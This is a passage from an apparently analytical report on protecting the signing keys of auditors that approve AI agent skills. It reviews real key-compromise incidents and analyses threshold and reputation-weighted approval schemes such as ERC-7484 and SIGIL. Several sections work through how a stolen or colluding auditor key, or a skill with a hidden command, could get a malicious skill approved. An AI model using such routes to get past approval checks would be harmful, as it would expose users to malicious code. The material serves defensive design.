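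The team contained the malicious release about three hours after the attack began. One of the two add-ons remained dangerous for about twelve hours, until the following morning. The attackers' remaining access had gone unnoticed for the 18 days between the incomplete replacement of credentials and the attack. The attackers still had access after the team's response, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions and exposed some of Aqua's internal code.

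Everyone who had run the affected versions had to assume that the attackers held any secret the scanner could reach. The number of victims is unknown, partly because an open-source project has no list of its users. Aqua could not warn every user directly. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, published its own notice, *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), the next day. It reported that a small number of the foundation's projects used the add-on in their builds.

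According to Aqua, the attackers also used stolen publishing tokens to release a self-spreading program on npm, a large registry of JavaScript software. The wider campaign hit an add-on for KICS, another scanner. (Aqua's report calls KICS its own product, but it belongs to Checkmarx, a different security company.) Aqua describes that as a parallel compromise, which leaves open whether the attackers got in with something they had stolen through Trivy. The campaign also reached LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to send requests to different AI models.

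The attackers kept access even after the credentials were withdrawn on 1 March. After 19 March the team deleted the malicious releases, restored the labels and locked down its accounts. Users still had to replace the secrets that the attackers had taken from them.

Users who had identified the add-on by the digest of a safe version, rather than by its label, continued to receive the code they had chosen. GitHub, which hosts the code, misleadingly showed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected labels. The attackers may have locked the labels after changing them, which would have protected the malicious version. The original code changes carried GitHub's signature and the attackers' did not, so software that checked for the signature could have detected the substitution.

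Aqua's commercial product was also unaffected, according to the company. It is built separately, with its own signing systems, and takes in new versions of the open-source scanner only after a delay and a security review. A relying party could easily copy the delay by waiting a few days before it accepts a newly approved skill. It would have to make an exception for urgent security fixes.

### How far the cases apply to AI auditors

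| | DigiNotar | Bit9 | Microsoft drivers | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver vouched for | Who runs a website | Which software may run | Which drivers Windows should trust | Whether software has known flaws |
| What the attackers controlled | Servers that could use the signing keys | An old signing certificate and its key | Developer accounts, but no Microsoft key | Release credentials, but no attestation key |
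| Time unnoticed | 9 days for the first forgeries; 49 for the one that did most harm | 200 days | Uncertain; 75 days from a known submission to the public warning | 3 hours for the malicious release; 18 days for the remaining access |
| Known harm | Interception at about 300,000 addresses, mostly in Iran | Malware sent to three customers | Security software shut down at organisations already under attack | Stolen secrets at an unknown number of users |
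| What revocation achieved | Little until browser makers rejected the whole company | Ended use of the certificate; blocking the signed files needed a product update | Blocked known drivers; more appeared within seven months | Failed at first; later stopped the releases but could not recover secrets |
| AI equivalent | Someone misuses an auditor's signing service | Someone steals an auditor's key | A publisher deceives an auditor | Someone takes over an auditor's scanning tool |

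A program that accepts every valid signature from a listed auditor will behave much as Bit9's product did, whether the signed file is a Windows program or a folder of instructions for an agent. Bit9 had stopped using its certificate and the Trivy team had tried to replace its credentials, but the old certificate and credentials still worked. An auditor of skills could make either mistake, since these mistakes have little to do with what the approver judges.

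How long a forgery would go unnoticed is harder to predict. Outsiders exposed the worst DigiNotar forgery and the Bit9 breach, and Sophos reported the second batch of malicious drivers. They could do so because some checks did not depend on the compromised approver, such as Chrome's special rule for Google and customers' other security tools. Skills have fewer such checks, and the existing ones rarely agree. If one scanner flagged a skill that a trusted auditor had approved, many users would reasonably suspect a false alarm. A forged approval for a subtly harmful skill might therefore go unnoticed for longer than the Bit9 malware did, although nobody has measured this.

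Removing a compromised auditor would probably be slower too. A few browser makers could revoke trust in DigiNotar for most of the world through software updates, and Microsoft and Bit9 each controlled the product that enforced their approvals. Nobody has that kind of control over skills as a whole. If the wholesaler keeps its own trust list, someone there has to hear about the theft and change the list, and the auditor may not know that the wholesaler relies on it. A large registry could remove the auditor for all its users at once, but only if their software checks the registry again after installation.

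The number of victims in these cases is a poor guide to how many there would be if an AI auditor's key were stolen. The attackers at DigiNotar and Bit9 could have deceived far more people than they did, but the DigiNotar attackers also had to redirect people's traffic in Iran, and the Bit9 attackers appear to have wanted only a few companies. The Trivy attackers reached many more organisations because those organisations' machines fetched and ran the scanner automatically. Agents that choose and load skills by themselves are more like those machines, so someone who stole an auditor's key could reach many agents without selecting any in advance.

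These precedents apply less strongly to model evaluations, because people usually read the reports themselves and the evaluator could publicly deny a forged one. A compromised key would matter more if companies or regulators began to deploy models automatically based on a signed result.

All four cases are also compromises that somebody discovered, so the 200 days at Bit9 may be short compared with thefts that remain undetected.

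## Can requiring several auditors contain one compromised key?

DigiNotar's forged certificates and Bit9's signed malware worked because the software checking them required only one approver's signature. The wholesaler can require more than one by setting a *threshold*, a rule that *k* of the *n* auditors on its trust list must approve an artefact before the approval counts. Someone who steals one auditor's key then still needs *k* − 1 other signatures.

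The acceptance rule needs one change:

> Accept *a* if at least *k* different auditors have each signed a statement about *a* that passes every check.

### How much a threshold helps

Suppose, for illustration, that the wholesaler lists five auditors and each has a 2% chance of a key compromise in any year. Suppose also that a compromise at one auditor doesn't make a compromise at the others more likely.

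If the wholesaler accepts an attestation from any one of the five auditors, an attacker needs only one key. The chance that all five keys stay safe for the year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 9.6%. This is almost five times the risk of relying on a single auditor, because each added auditor brings another key that can approve anything.

If the wholesaler requires three of the five, the attacker needs three keys. The chance that he gets three particular keys and not the other two is 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.00077%. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, which brings the chance to 0.0077%. Adding the tiny chances of four or five compromises makes it 0.0078%, or about one year in 13,000. In general, if each key has a chance *p* of compromise,

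> P(at least *k* of *n* keys) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*.

This slightly overstates the danger because it counts thefts that happen months apart. If the first auditor revokes its key before the third theft, the attacker is one signature short. The assumption that thefts are independent is a much bigger problem, and it understates the danger.

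Suppose all five auditors sign through the same cloud service, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker takes it over and can sign in all their names. If three of the five must sign, the total risk becomes 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.0078%, or 0.51%. The shared service accounts for more than 98% of that, so requiring a fourth signature would barely change the total.

| Signatures required, of five | Risk from separate thefts | Risk with the shared service | Chance that too few auditors are available |
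|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.88% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.51% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 0.50% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.50% | 41% |

The last column assumes that each auditor has a 10% chance of not delivering a verdict in time.

Spreading the auditors across different services helps more than raising the threshold. If only two of the five used the shared service, an attacker who took it over would still need a third key from elsewhere, and the total risk would fall from 0.51% to about 0.04%. In the DigiNotar breach, the intruder controlled all eight servers that managed certificates, so requiring signatures from three of them would not have stopped the attack.

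### Cost, delay and missing auditors

Three audits cost about three times as much as one, which hardly matters for automated scans of skills but matters a great deal for frontier models. Shen and colleagues measured how much four audit methods use language models, and running all four on an average skill would take about 4.5% of the monthly allowance they assume for a $20 subscription, or 90 cents. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, three audits of a frontier model would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million even at the least thorough level.

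The wholesaler also has to wait for the third-fastest auditor instead of the fastest. The delay is most harmful when a publisher fixes a security flaw. The repaired skill has a new digest, so it needs three new approvals, while the flawed version keeps its approvals until somebody revokes them.

A smaller committee may be better value. Under the same assumptions, requiring two of three auditors gives a 0.12% risk from separate thefts and 0.62% with the shared service. Requiring three of five lowers the second figure only to 0.51% and takes two more audits. The extra auditors would be worth paying for once the shared service was removed.

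### ERC-7484 and counting each auditor once

*ERC-7484* (Kopp and zeroknots, 2023), an Ethereum proposal, describes an auditor threshold that software can enforce. It covers smart accounts, which are controlled by a program, and the add-on modules that other people write for them. The user names the auditors she accepts, called attesters, and sets a threshold. The auditors record their attestations in a registry. Before the account uses a module for the first time, it must check the module against the registry, which counts how many of the named auditors have a current attestation for it. If the count is below the threshold, the registry returns an error, which the account must treat as a security risk. The proposal recommends cancelling the transaction in that case. It also recommends repeating the check whenever the module runs.

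The proposal requires the registry to refuse a module if any named auditor has revoked its attestation, even if enough others still approve. This lets a single auditor who finds a flaw stop the module everywhere. But someone who stole an auditor's key could also block every module that auditor had approved, and with five auditors the chance of at least one such theft is the 9.6% calculated above. The proposal's sample code only leaves the revoked attestation out of the count, so a developer who copied it would not get the behaviour the text requires.

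Kopp and zeroknots favour a single registry for everyone, partly because a revocation then reaches all accounts at once. They acknowledge that the registry is a single point of failure. An attacker who compromised it could attest to a malicious module on behalf of a trusted auditor, and presumably on behalf of three or five. The registry would then be a shared weakness, like the signing service in the example.

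A threshold also fails if the software counts one auditor twice. Rhinestone, a company that makes tools for smart accounts, built the proposal's reference registry, according to the forum thread *ERC-7484*. The security firm Ackee Blockchain reviewed that registry over seven working days in April 2024. Its *Rhinestone Module Registry Audit Summary* (2024) lists 20 findings, including a medium-severity one titled "Attesters are not de-duplicated".

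Suppose the wholesaler required three approvals, but an editing mistake had put the invoice skill's auditor on its list three times, along with two other firms. Software that checked each entry separately would count that auditor's one approval three times, so stealing its key would be enough. The yearly risk would rise from 0.008% to the full 2% for a single key. Even one auditor listed twice among the five entries would raise it to 0.12%, the same as requiring two of three auditors.

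It is unclear whether Rhinestone fixed the fault. Ackee Blockchain recommended that it address all the reported issues, but the summary does not record what Rhinestone did. ERC-7484 requires the registry to reject any list that is not unique and sorted. Sorting makes repeats easy to find because it puts them next to each other. This requirement does not prove that Rhinestone's code includes the check, and the proposal's own sample code omits it.

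Other programmers have made the same mistake. CodeHawks' *RegistryFactory should validate that there are no duplicate attesters* (2024), a submission to a security-review contest, reports it in a program that creates smart accounts. The contest's judge first rejected the finding because only the program's owner could add an auditor twice, then accepted it on appeal as a low-severity flaw. Zellic's *Multisig ISM allows duplicated signatures* reports a high-severity version in software for sending messages between blockchains. That program accepted repeated signatures rather than repeated names on a list, which is worse because an attacker may be able to submit the signatures himself, whereas an administrator writes the list.

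Removing a compromised auditor can itself cause an outage. According to CodeHawks' *Removing an attester in the RegistryFactory will result in a DOS* (2024), the same account-creating program filled the gap left by a removed auditor with the last name on the list. This usually put the list out of order, so the registry would reject it and nobody could open a new account.

Comparing keys or addresses cannot reveal whether two of them belong to the same firm, or whether two firms have the same owner, so whoever draws up the list of auditors has to check this by hand. The threshold also needs protection, because an attacker who can change it from three to one needs only a single key. Rhinestone's *Module Registry* guide therefore tells developers to restrict who can call the function that sets the threshold.

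The Ethereum proposal *ERC-8107*, a trust registry for AI agents, accepts an agent if one sufficiently strong chain of vouching leads to it, but does not combine weaker chains. One compromised key at the right point in a chain could therefore be enough to get an agent accepted, as it would be if any one of five auditors could approve content.

### SIGIL and votes weighted by reputation

In ERC-7484 each user picks the auditors, and every auditor counts equally. SIGIL, the research design by Shen and colleagues, has a committee decide for all users and gives more weight to auditors with a good record.

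A developer first submits a skill, and SIGIL computes an identifier by hashing the content together with the developer, the previous version and the time. A changed skill therefore needs a new audit. At least five auditors put down deposits to claim the job, and each votes "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain". SIGIL then combines the votes as follows:

> safe score = reputation of those voting "safe" ÷ reputation of those voting "safe" or "unsafe"

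The registry admits the skill if the score is at least 0.6. An auditor's reputation ranges from 0 to 1,000 and starts at 100. The size of an auditor's deposit has no effect on its vote, so a rich attacker cannot gain influence just by depositing more.

When the vote closes, auditors who agreed with the outcome receive a reward, and those who disagreed pay the fine of twice the base reward. Reputation changes later. If an approved skill survives a monitoring period without incident, each auditor who voted "safe" gains 15 points. If someone proves the skill malicious, those auditors lose 30 points and pay a fine. Reputation also shrinks by about 0.5% per period, so that auditors cannot rely indefinitely on past successes.

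SIGIL's mandatory loader checks each skill against its approved record and enforces the permissions the skill declared. Shen and colleagues made 250 altered versions of 50 clean skills, and the loader blocked all of them. The loader's own checks took less than half a millisecond, and the registry query added an average of 51 to 157 milliseconds. But a skill that the committee wrongly approves will load for everyone who uses the registry.

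Shen and colleagues tested six automated auditing methods on 1,079 skills, 779 malicious and 300 harmless. A committee of all six, which needed four "safe" votes to approve a skill, judged 97.6% of the skills correctly. It approved 1.5% of the malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones. The best single method, SkillScan, judged 96.0% correctly. It approved 5.7% of the malicious skills and rejected no harmless ones. The committee caught about 30 more malicious skills than SkillScan and rejected about 14 more harmless ones.

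That is a real gain, but the test used a simplified committee in which every method had one equal vote, with no reputation, deposits or fines. Scanners had also helped to select and label the skills, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the scanners' results. They repeated the test with different numbers of methods.

| "Safe" votes required | Malicious skills approved | Harmless skills rejected |
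|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 2.4% | 21.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 7, with an imagined seventh method of average quality | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| 5 of 7, with an imagined seventh method as good as the best | 0.4% | 4.5% |

Adding an auditor can make the committee less useful. On average, a committee of seven methods rejected more than three times as many harmless skills as a committee of six, because approval required one more "safe" vote and the seventh method often did not vote "safe".

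Shen and colleagues simulated 20 auditors over 100 rounds of voting, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the auditors colluding. They report that accuracy improved over time at all three levels, as fines and lost reputation weakened the colluders, and they give 40% as the highest share the system can tolerate. This limit mostly follows from the 0.6 threshold. Colluders with 40% of the reputation cannot approve a malicious skill if every honest auditor votes against it. But they can block harmless skills fairly easily, because the honest auditors together reach exactly 0.6, and one mistake among them brings the score below it.

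A second simulation used committees of five. A malicious skill got through 0.18% of the time with 30% colluders and 0.84% of the time with 40%. These low rates depend on the colluders being newcomers, whom established auditors easily outvote. When Shen and colleagues let newcomers start with a reputation of 400 instead of 100, the rates rose to 2.8% and 7.9%. If all the auditors had equal reputations, three colluders out of five would be enough to pass a malicious skill, and the threshold formula gives rates of 16% and 32%.

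### A stolen key with a good reputation

A thief who steals an established auditor's key also gains that auditor's reputation. Suppose five auditors with reputations of 900, 300, 200, 100 and 100 review a malicious skill, and the thief holds the key of the auditor with 900.

| Votes | Safe score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 900 votes "safe"; the others vote "unsafe" | 900 ÷ 1,600 = 0.56 | Refused |
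| 900 and one 100 vote "safe"; the others vote "unsafe" | 1,000 ÷ 1,600 = 0.625 | Approved |
| 900 votes "safe"; 300 abstains; the others vote "unsafe" | 900 ÷ 1,300 = 0.69 | Approved |
| 900 votes "safe"; one 100 abstains; the others vote "unsafe" | 900 ÷ 1,500 = 0.60 | Approved |

The thief needs only one of the other four auditors, even a newcomer, to make a mistake or abstain. A careful auditor might abstain on a skill it does not understand, so a confusing skill would help the thief.

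The minimum of five auditors doesn't always prevent one colluder from approving a skill alone, though Shen and colleagues argue that it does. The score weights votes by reputation, so one key can decide the result whenever its reputation is at least one and a half times that of all the opposing voters combined. For example, a key with 600 points can outvote four newcomers. Such keys would be common in a mature system, since honest auditors reached about 745 points in the paper's longest simulation. But their peers would also have high reputations, so the danger is greatest when one veteran is grouped with several newcomers.

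The penalties do little to stop the thief quickly. The first proven bad vote would lower the key's reputation from 900 to 870, and it would take 27 such votes to reach a newcomer's level, unless fines exhausted the auditor's deposit first.

The paper does not treat key theft separately from collusion. Its threat model includes dishonest auditors, fake auditor identities and tampering on users' machines, but not an honest auditor whose key has been stolen. It does consider stolen buyer keys, and its design encrypts each delivery separately so that one buyer's stolen key exposes only that buyer's purchases. For auditors, it assumes that honest ones continue to hold most of the reputation. In the example above, one stolen key is enough to break that assumption, since 900 is more than half of 1,600.

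A simple fix would be to require "safe" votes from at least three auditors as well as a score of 0.6. The thief in the example would then need two more auditors, and a crowd of fake newcomers would still lack the reputation to win. Counting abstentions in the total would close the other gap, but it would also make unpopular skills harder to approve. Random selection of auditors also matters. In SIGIL's description, auditors claim jobs themselves. If places go to whoever claims first, a thief could fill the other four with his own newcomers.

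### Errors that auditors share

A threshold is also meant to catch honest mistakes, which again depends on the auditors making different ones. Suppose each of five auditors misses 7% of malicious skills, the rate Yang and colleagues found for one scanner. If their mistakes are independent, three or more will miss the same skill only 0.31% of the time. If all five run that scanner with the same language model, they will nearly always miss the same skills, so the rate stays at about 7%. The wholesaler could not tell from the five firms' signatures whether they had used the same scanner and model.

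A stolen key makes such mistakes more useful to an attacker. He already has one approval, so he needs to deceive only two of the remaining four auditors. If their mistakes are independent, his chance of success per attempt rises from 0.31% to 2.7%, and he would need about 37 attempts on average instead of 325. Auditors would remove much of this advantage if they refused to review endless variants of a rejected skill.

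Auditors that share tools can lose their keys together, as well as make the same mistakes. If three auditors had run the compromised version of Trivy on machines with access to their signing keys, one malicious update could have given the attacker all three keys. Shared data can have a similar effect. If several auditors rely on the same list of known malicious skills, someone who removes an entry could lead all of them to approve that skill. The independence grades described earlier would show the wholesaler some of these shared dependencies before it chose its auditors. Dividing an auditor's key among its staff, which a later section covers, would not remove them.

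A simple count of votes can also fail when auditors check for different things, as the scanners on ClawHub do. If four of the wholesaler's auditors scan for known malware and only the fifth reads the instructions, a skill with a hidden command will get four honest "safe" votes and one "unsafe", and a three-of-five rule will approve it. The wholesaler could set a threshold for each kind of check, such as two auditors who have read the instructions in full. It could also hold a skill for human review whenever any auditor votes "unsafe". A thief with one key could then delay good skills, but could not block them permanently.

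SIGIL's fines may make auditors more alike. An auditor's reward is proportional to its reputation, so a newcomer with 100 points earns a tenth of the base reward for agreeing with the majority and loses twice the base reward for disagreeing. It has to agree more than 95% of the time to break even on these payments, while an auditor with the maximum reputation only has to agree two-thirds of the time. In one simulation, auditors who voted correctly 80% of the time still made money, but everyone received the maximum reward from the start. Under the actual rule, a newcomer with that record would lose money on average.

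Auditors are also paid the same whichever method they use, although the most demanding method that Shen and colleagues measured used twelve times as many tokens as the one that used the fewest. A newcomer that wants to stay in business therefore has good reason to run whatever cheap scanner most of the others run and vote according to its results. The auditors would then share that scanner's mistakes without having agreed to cooperate.

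If a re-audit later finds the skill malicious, SIGIL divides 40% of the fines paid by the auditors who approved it among the dissenters. A lone dissenter among five would receive 3.2 times the base reward, which is more than the fine it had already paid of twice the base reward. Two dissenters would each receive 1.2 times the base reward and lose money overall, though they would also gain reputation.

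The compensation arrives only if somebody exposes the skill as malicious. Suppose a new auditor finds a hidden command and expects the other four to vote "safe". Counting only these payments, it earns more by dissenting if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 40%. It could be certain that the skill is malicious and still expect nobody to prove it. It could present the evidence itself and claim the whistleblower's 30% of the fines, but it would have to pay for the re-audit if the re-audit upheld the original verdict.

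How auditors would behave under these rules is unknown. The simulations give each auditor a fixed chance of voting correctly, or a fixed plan to cheat, so none can learn to copy the others. Hiding the votes until all are in would make direct copying harder, but auditors could still guess the majority's view by running the most popular scanner. Paying some auditors to use an unusual method, and not fining them for disagreeing, would be a more direct remedy.

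## How can auditors protect and replace their keys?

A threshold limits what a thief can do with one auditor's key, but each auditor still has to protect its key and be able to replace it. The security firm that approved the invoice skill could start by moving its key off its ordinary computers.

### Hardware

Valuable keys are usually kept in a hardware security module like DigiNotar's, which never releases the key. A small firm can use a USB token or rent a key service from a cloud provider. An intruder in the firm's network then cannot copy the key, so he cannot sign anything more once the firm has shut him out.

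Until then, he may be able to sign whatever he likes. In August 2008 an intruder gained access to a system that Red Hat, the Linux company, used to sign software, and used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe, because extracting it from the custom hardware required physical access to the machine. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes the case and treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key.

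Keeping the key in a hardware device makes no difference on the day of the attack, but it makes the clean-up easier. If the device records each signature and the firm stores that record somewhere else, the firm knows how many forgeries to look for. DigiNotar's investigators had no such record because the company's hardware module deleted its logs when someone switched it off.

Hardware also doesn't prevent the firm's own staff from misusing a key. Quarry Systems' *Trust root*, the documentation for a tool that signs audit records, says that a key service does not stop an operator with legitimate access from signing a false record.

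### Requiring two people

The firm can prevent any one insider from signing alone by splitting the power to sign. One method divides a key mathematically into shares, so that several holders together produce one ordinary signature. The other gives each person a separate key and requires, say, two signatures on every statement. Samuel and colleagues chose the second method because it is simple and avoids the difficult set-up that many schemes for dividing a key need. Its drawback is that there are more signatures to store and check.

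Either method prevents an employee who has been bribed, or whose laptop is infected, from approving a skill alone. Neither method helps if the second signer approves whatever the first one sends, or if both rely on the same falsified scan report. The keys also have to be stored in different places. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more security than a single key. They also recommend generating the keys with different software, since a flaw in one program could make all its keys guessable.

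Two people can sign a few careful reviews a day, but not thousands of automated scans. An auditing firm therefore needs some keys that sign automatically, and a way to limit the damage when somebody steals one.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for protecting and replacing signing keys. Samuel and colleagues built it for software updates after finding that, in most update systems, an attacker with one stolen key could install malware on users' machines. Auditors that publish attestations have a similar problem and could adapt the framework as follows.

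| Role | What its keys would sign for an auditor | Where the keys belong | What a thief gains from this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, including root | Offline, with several people | Everything, because he can list his own keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The list of current attestations, with their digests | Offline, with a threshold | Nothing at first; he also needs the next two roles |
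| Snapshot ("release" in 2010) | A record of the latest version of each list | An internal server | Nothing at first |
| Timestamp | A short-lived note of the newest snapshot | A server that signs automatically | The power to hide new approvals and withdrawals until the other files expire |

The last column assumes that the thief can also answer the relying party's requests, for example by controlling the download site.

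An offline root is an auditor's most useful safeguard. The wholesaler puts the firm's root keys on its trust list, and the firm uses those keys to sign a list of the daily keys that the wholesaler's software should accept. If a thief takes a daily key, the firm signs a new list without it, and nobody at the wholesaler has to edit anything. The firm needs the root keys only to change the list of daily keys, so they can stay in a safe for most of the year.

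The middle roles provide less protection than they appear to in the table. Many projects will sign with the snapshot and timestamp keys automatically, perhaps on the same server. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role then carries nearly all the responsibility for what users install.

A role can also delegate part of its authority. In a trial with Python's public software library, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 packages its own role, so that a developer's key could approve only that developer's package. An auditor could similarly give its automated scanner a key that counts only for scan results. This departs from a rule in The Update Framework's current specification, which forbids automated keys for any role that users ultimately rely on when they install files. It would be tolerable only if the wholesaler's policy also required a verdict from a human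 reviewer.

Every file in the framework has an expiry date, so an attacker can't replay an old list forever. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp expire after perhaps a day or two and the root after several years, because renewing the root often would mean repeatedly taking its keys out of the safe. Expiry depends on the relying party's clock, so an attacker who can set that clock back can get an expired list accepted.

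### Replacing the root keys

Whoever replaces a root key has to get software that trusts only the old key to accept the new one. Fedora, another Linux project, had this problem in the same month as Red Hat, after an intruder broke into its signing server. It sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key. The intruder might have had the old key too, and could then have sent out a fake new key the same way.

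The Update Framework avoids this by requiring a threshold of old keys as well as a threshold of new ones. In its specification's example, version 1 of the root file has a threshold of two and version 2 has a threshold of three. Suppose the security firm makes that change and replaces every key:

1. The new keyholders generate their keys on separate machines, and the firm writes version 2 of the root file, listing the new public keys.
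2. Two of the old keyholders sign it, which shows that the change is authorised.
3. Three of the new keyholders sign it too, which shows that they hold working keys.
4. The firm publishes version 2 and leaves version 1 available.
5. The wholesaler's software, which trusts version 1, downloads version 2. It checks both sets of signatures and that the version number has risen by exactly one.
6. The software saves version 2 and looks for version 3. It continues until there are no more, then checks that the latest version has not expired.

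Because the software goes through every version in order, a machine that has been off for three years can still catch up to the latest one. Someone who steals one old key cannot start a separate chain of versions.

A thief who steals enough root keys to meet the signing threshold can sign a valid new root file that lists only his own keys, and the firm can't reliably undo that with a later file. The specification says to replace the root "out-of-band", meaning outside the framework, such as by calling a known contact at each customer. It also advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

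Auditors can also lose keys through fire, forgetfulness or a failed device. If two of three root keys are needed to authorise a successor and two are lost, the remaining holder cannot authorise one. Existing approvals would keep working until the root file expired, after which the wholesaler's software would refuse to update. The firm would then have to distribute a new root out-of-band, but no thief would be using the old keys in the meantime. Losing a lesser key is easier to fix. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a vendor's guide, explains that the vendor's customers can generate a new targets key as long as they still have the root key.

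Samuel and colleagues suggest that a small project can manage with two root keys and require both to sign. This protects against the theft of one key, but accidentally losing either one means losing the root. Requiring two of three keys is safer for an auditor, since the firm can lose one and still sign with the other two.

The wholesaler's software also has to check for the new list promptly. In a GitHub discussion, a developer acknowledged that the signing tool cosign did not check for a new root first, so it could miss the replacement of a compromised key until its saved timestamp expired. The specification puts the root check at the start of every update.

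### Storm-0558 and the key that nobody retired

A firm can have a good procedure for replacing keys and stop using it. Microsoft did this with a key for signing login tokens, which let people open their email without entering a password each time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the case in detail.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 for its consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for business accounts automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had no system to warn staff about the age of active keys.

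In May 2023 the key was about seven years old and still worked. Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft and others link to China, was using it to forge login tokens. The tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checking software let them open business and government mailboxes too. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, in some cases for at least six weeks. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China.

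The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a rule it had written triggered several alerts. The rule used a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. It also fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys, generating the new ones in its infrastructure for business accounts.

When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how the group had got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

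The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up the manual replacements, finished automating them or set an alert for old keys. That seems right, but replacing the key would not have revealed the theft to Microsoft. A thief who still had access to where Microsoft kept its keys could also have taken the next one. Replacement also requires that the old key stop working, which the Trivy team failed to ensure for all its credentials.

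Replacing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use a key whose theft goes unnoticed. If a theft is equally likely on any day, a stolen key with a 30-day life has 15 days left on average, and one with a one-year life has about six months. The Board recommends automatic replacement at short intervals, such as monthly. For attestations, this works only if relying parties have independent proof of when each signature existed, because a thief can backdate forgeries.

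Two of the Board's other recommendations also suit an auditor. The Board wants companies to keep logs of access to a key for as long as the key is active and at least two years afterwards, because Microsoft could not tell from its logs when or how its key was stolen. It also recommends recording every token when it is issued and refusing any token that is not in the record. An auditor can apply the second recommendation by keeping a public log of its approvals.

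### Keys that last for minutes

Sigstore, the signing service that Tan and colleagues' promotion gate relies on, limits a key's life to a few minutes. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five such systems, describes them as replacing developers' long-lived keys with short-lived credentials from outside identity and certificate services.

To sign a verdict, a reviewer at the security firm logs in through an identity provider such as Google. A program on her computer creates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the proof, issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the key to her account, and records the certificate in a public log. The program signs the verdict and sends the signature to a second log, Rekor, which returns a signed timestamp. The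 program then discards the private key.

The wholesaler's trust list would hold the reviewer's account name and identity provider instead of a public key. The wholesaler's software would check that Fulcio issued the certificate to that account, that both logs contain the expected entries, and that the time Rekor recorded falls within the certificate's validity period.

Someone who steals the reviewer's laptop a month later won't find a key on it. But attackers have new targets, which Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes.

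| What the attacker controls | What he can do | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's account | Sign anything that account may sign | A second login factor; the provider's account recovery |
| The identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Account owners who watch the logs |
| Fulcio | Sign as anybody | The certificate log; Sigstore's root keys can withdraw trust in Fulcio |
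| Rekor | Make late signatures look timely, or deny that real ones exist | Outsiders who check the log |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate every part of Sigstore | Outsiders may notice, but Sigstore cannot recover by itself |

Five people at different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys offline, and three of them must sign to add new top-level keys. A small auditor probably couldn't protect its own keys this well. But if all five of the wholesaler's auditors use Sigstore, an attacker who controls Fulcio can sign in all their names, as with the shared signing service in the earlier example.

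Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies the method to agent cards, the files that describe AI agents to other agents. An automated build process signs each card through Sigstore, and Red Hat claims there is "nothing to rotate". That is true of the signing key, but someone still has to protect the build process. PyPI, Python's package library, warns that such signatures do not replace limits on who can start the process that publishes software. Red Hat's system also accepts unsigned cards so that teams can adopt it gradually. Until it requires signatures, an attacker can replace a signed card with an unsigned one. Red Hat also points out that a signature doesn't prove that an agent has the skills listed on its card.

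### Who reads the log?

A log helps expose a forged approval because a thief must publish the approval there for relying parties to accept it. In Sigstore, software must not trust a certificate that is missing from the certificate log. But Sigstore notes that the identity provider publishes no comparable record of the logins it has confirmed.

The log combines the digests of all its entries, pair by pair, into a single digest that its operator signs. Anyone with yesterday's digest can check that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged. But the operator could still keep two logs, one with the forgery for the wholesaler and one without it for the security firm. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this by signing the log's digest after checking that the log has only grown since their last visit. If relying parties require signatures from, say, three of five witnesses,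 a dishonest operator would need to mislead or recruit several of them. Witnessing is still developing. transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, offers test witnesses and describes its production witness as in preparation.

Witnesses do not judge the entries. In transparency.dev's example, a witness for a log of device software could not tell whether the software was genuine. Three witnesses would also sign a log that contained a forged approval of a payment-stealing skill. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people often do only some of these checks and assume the log is fully verified.

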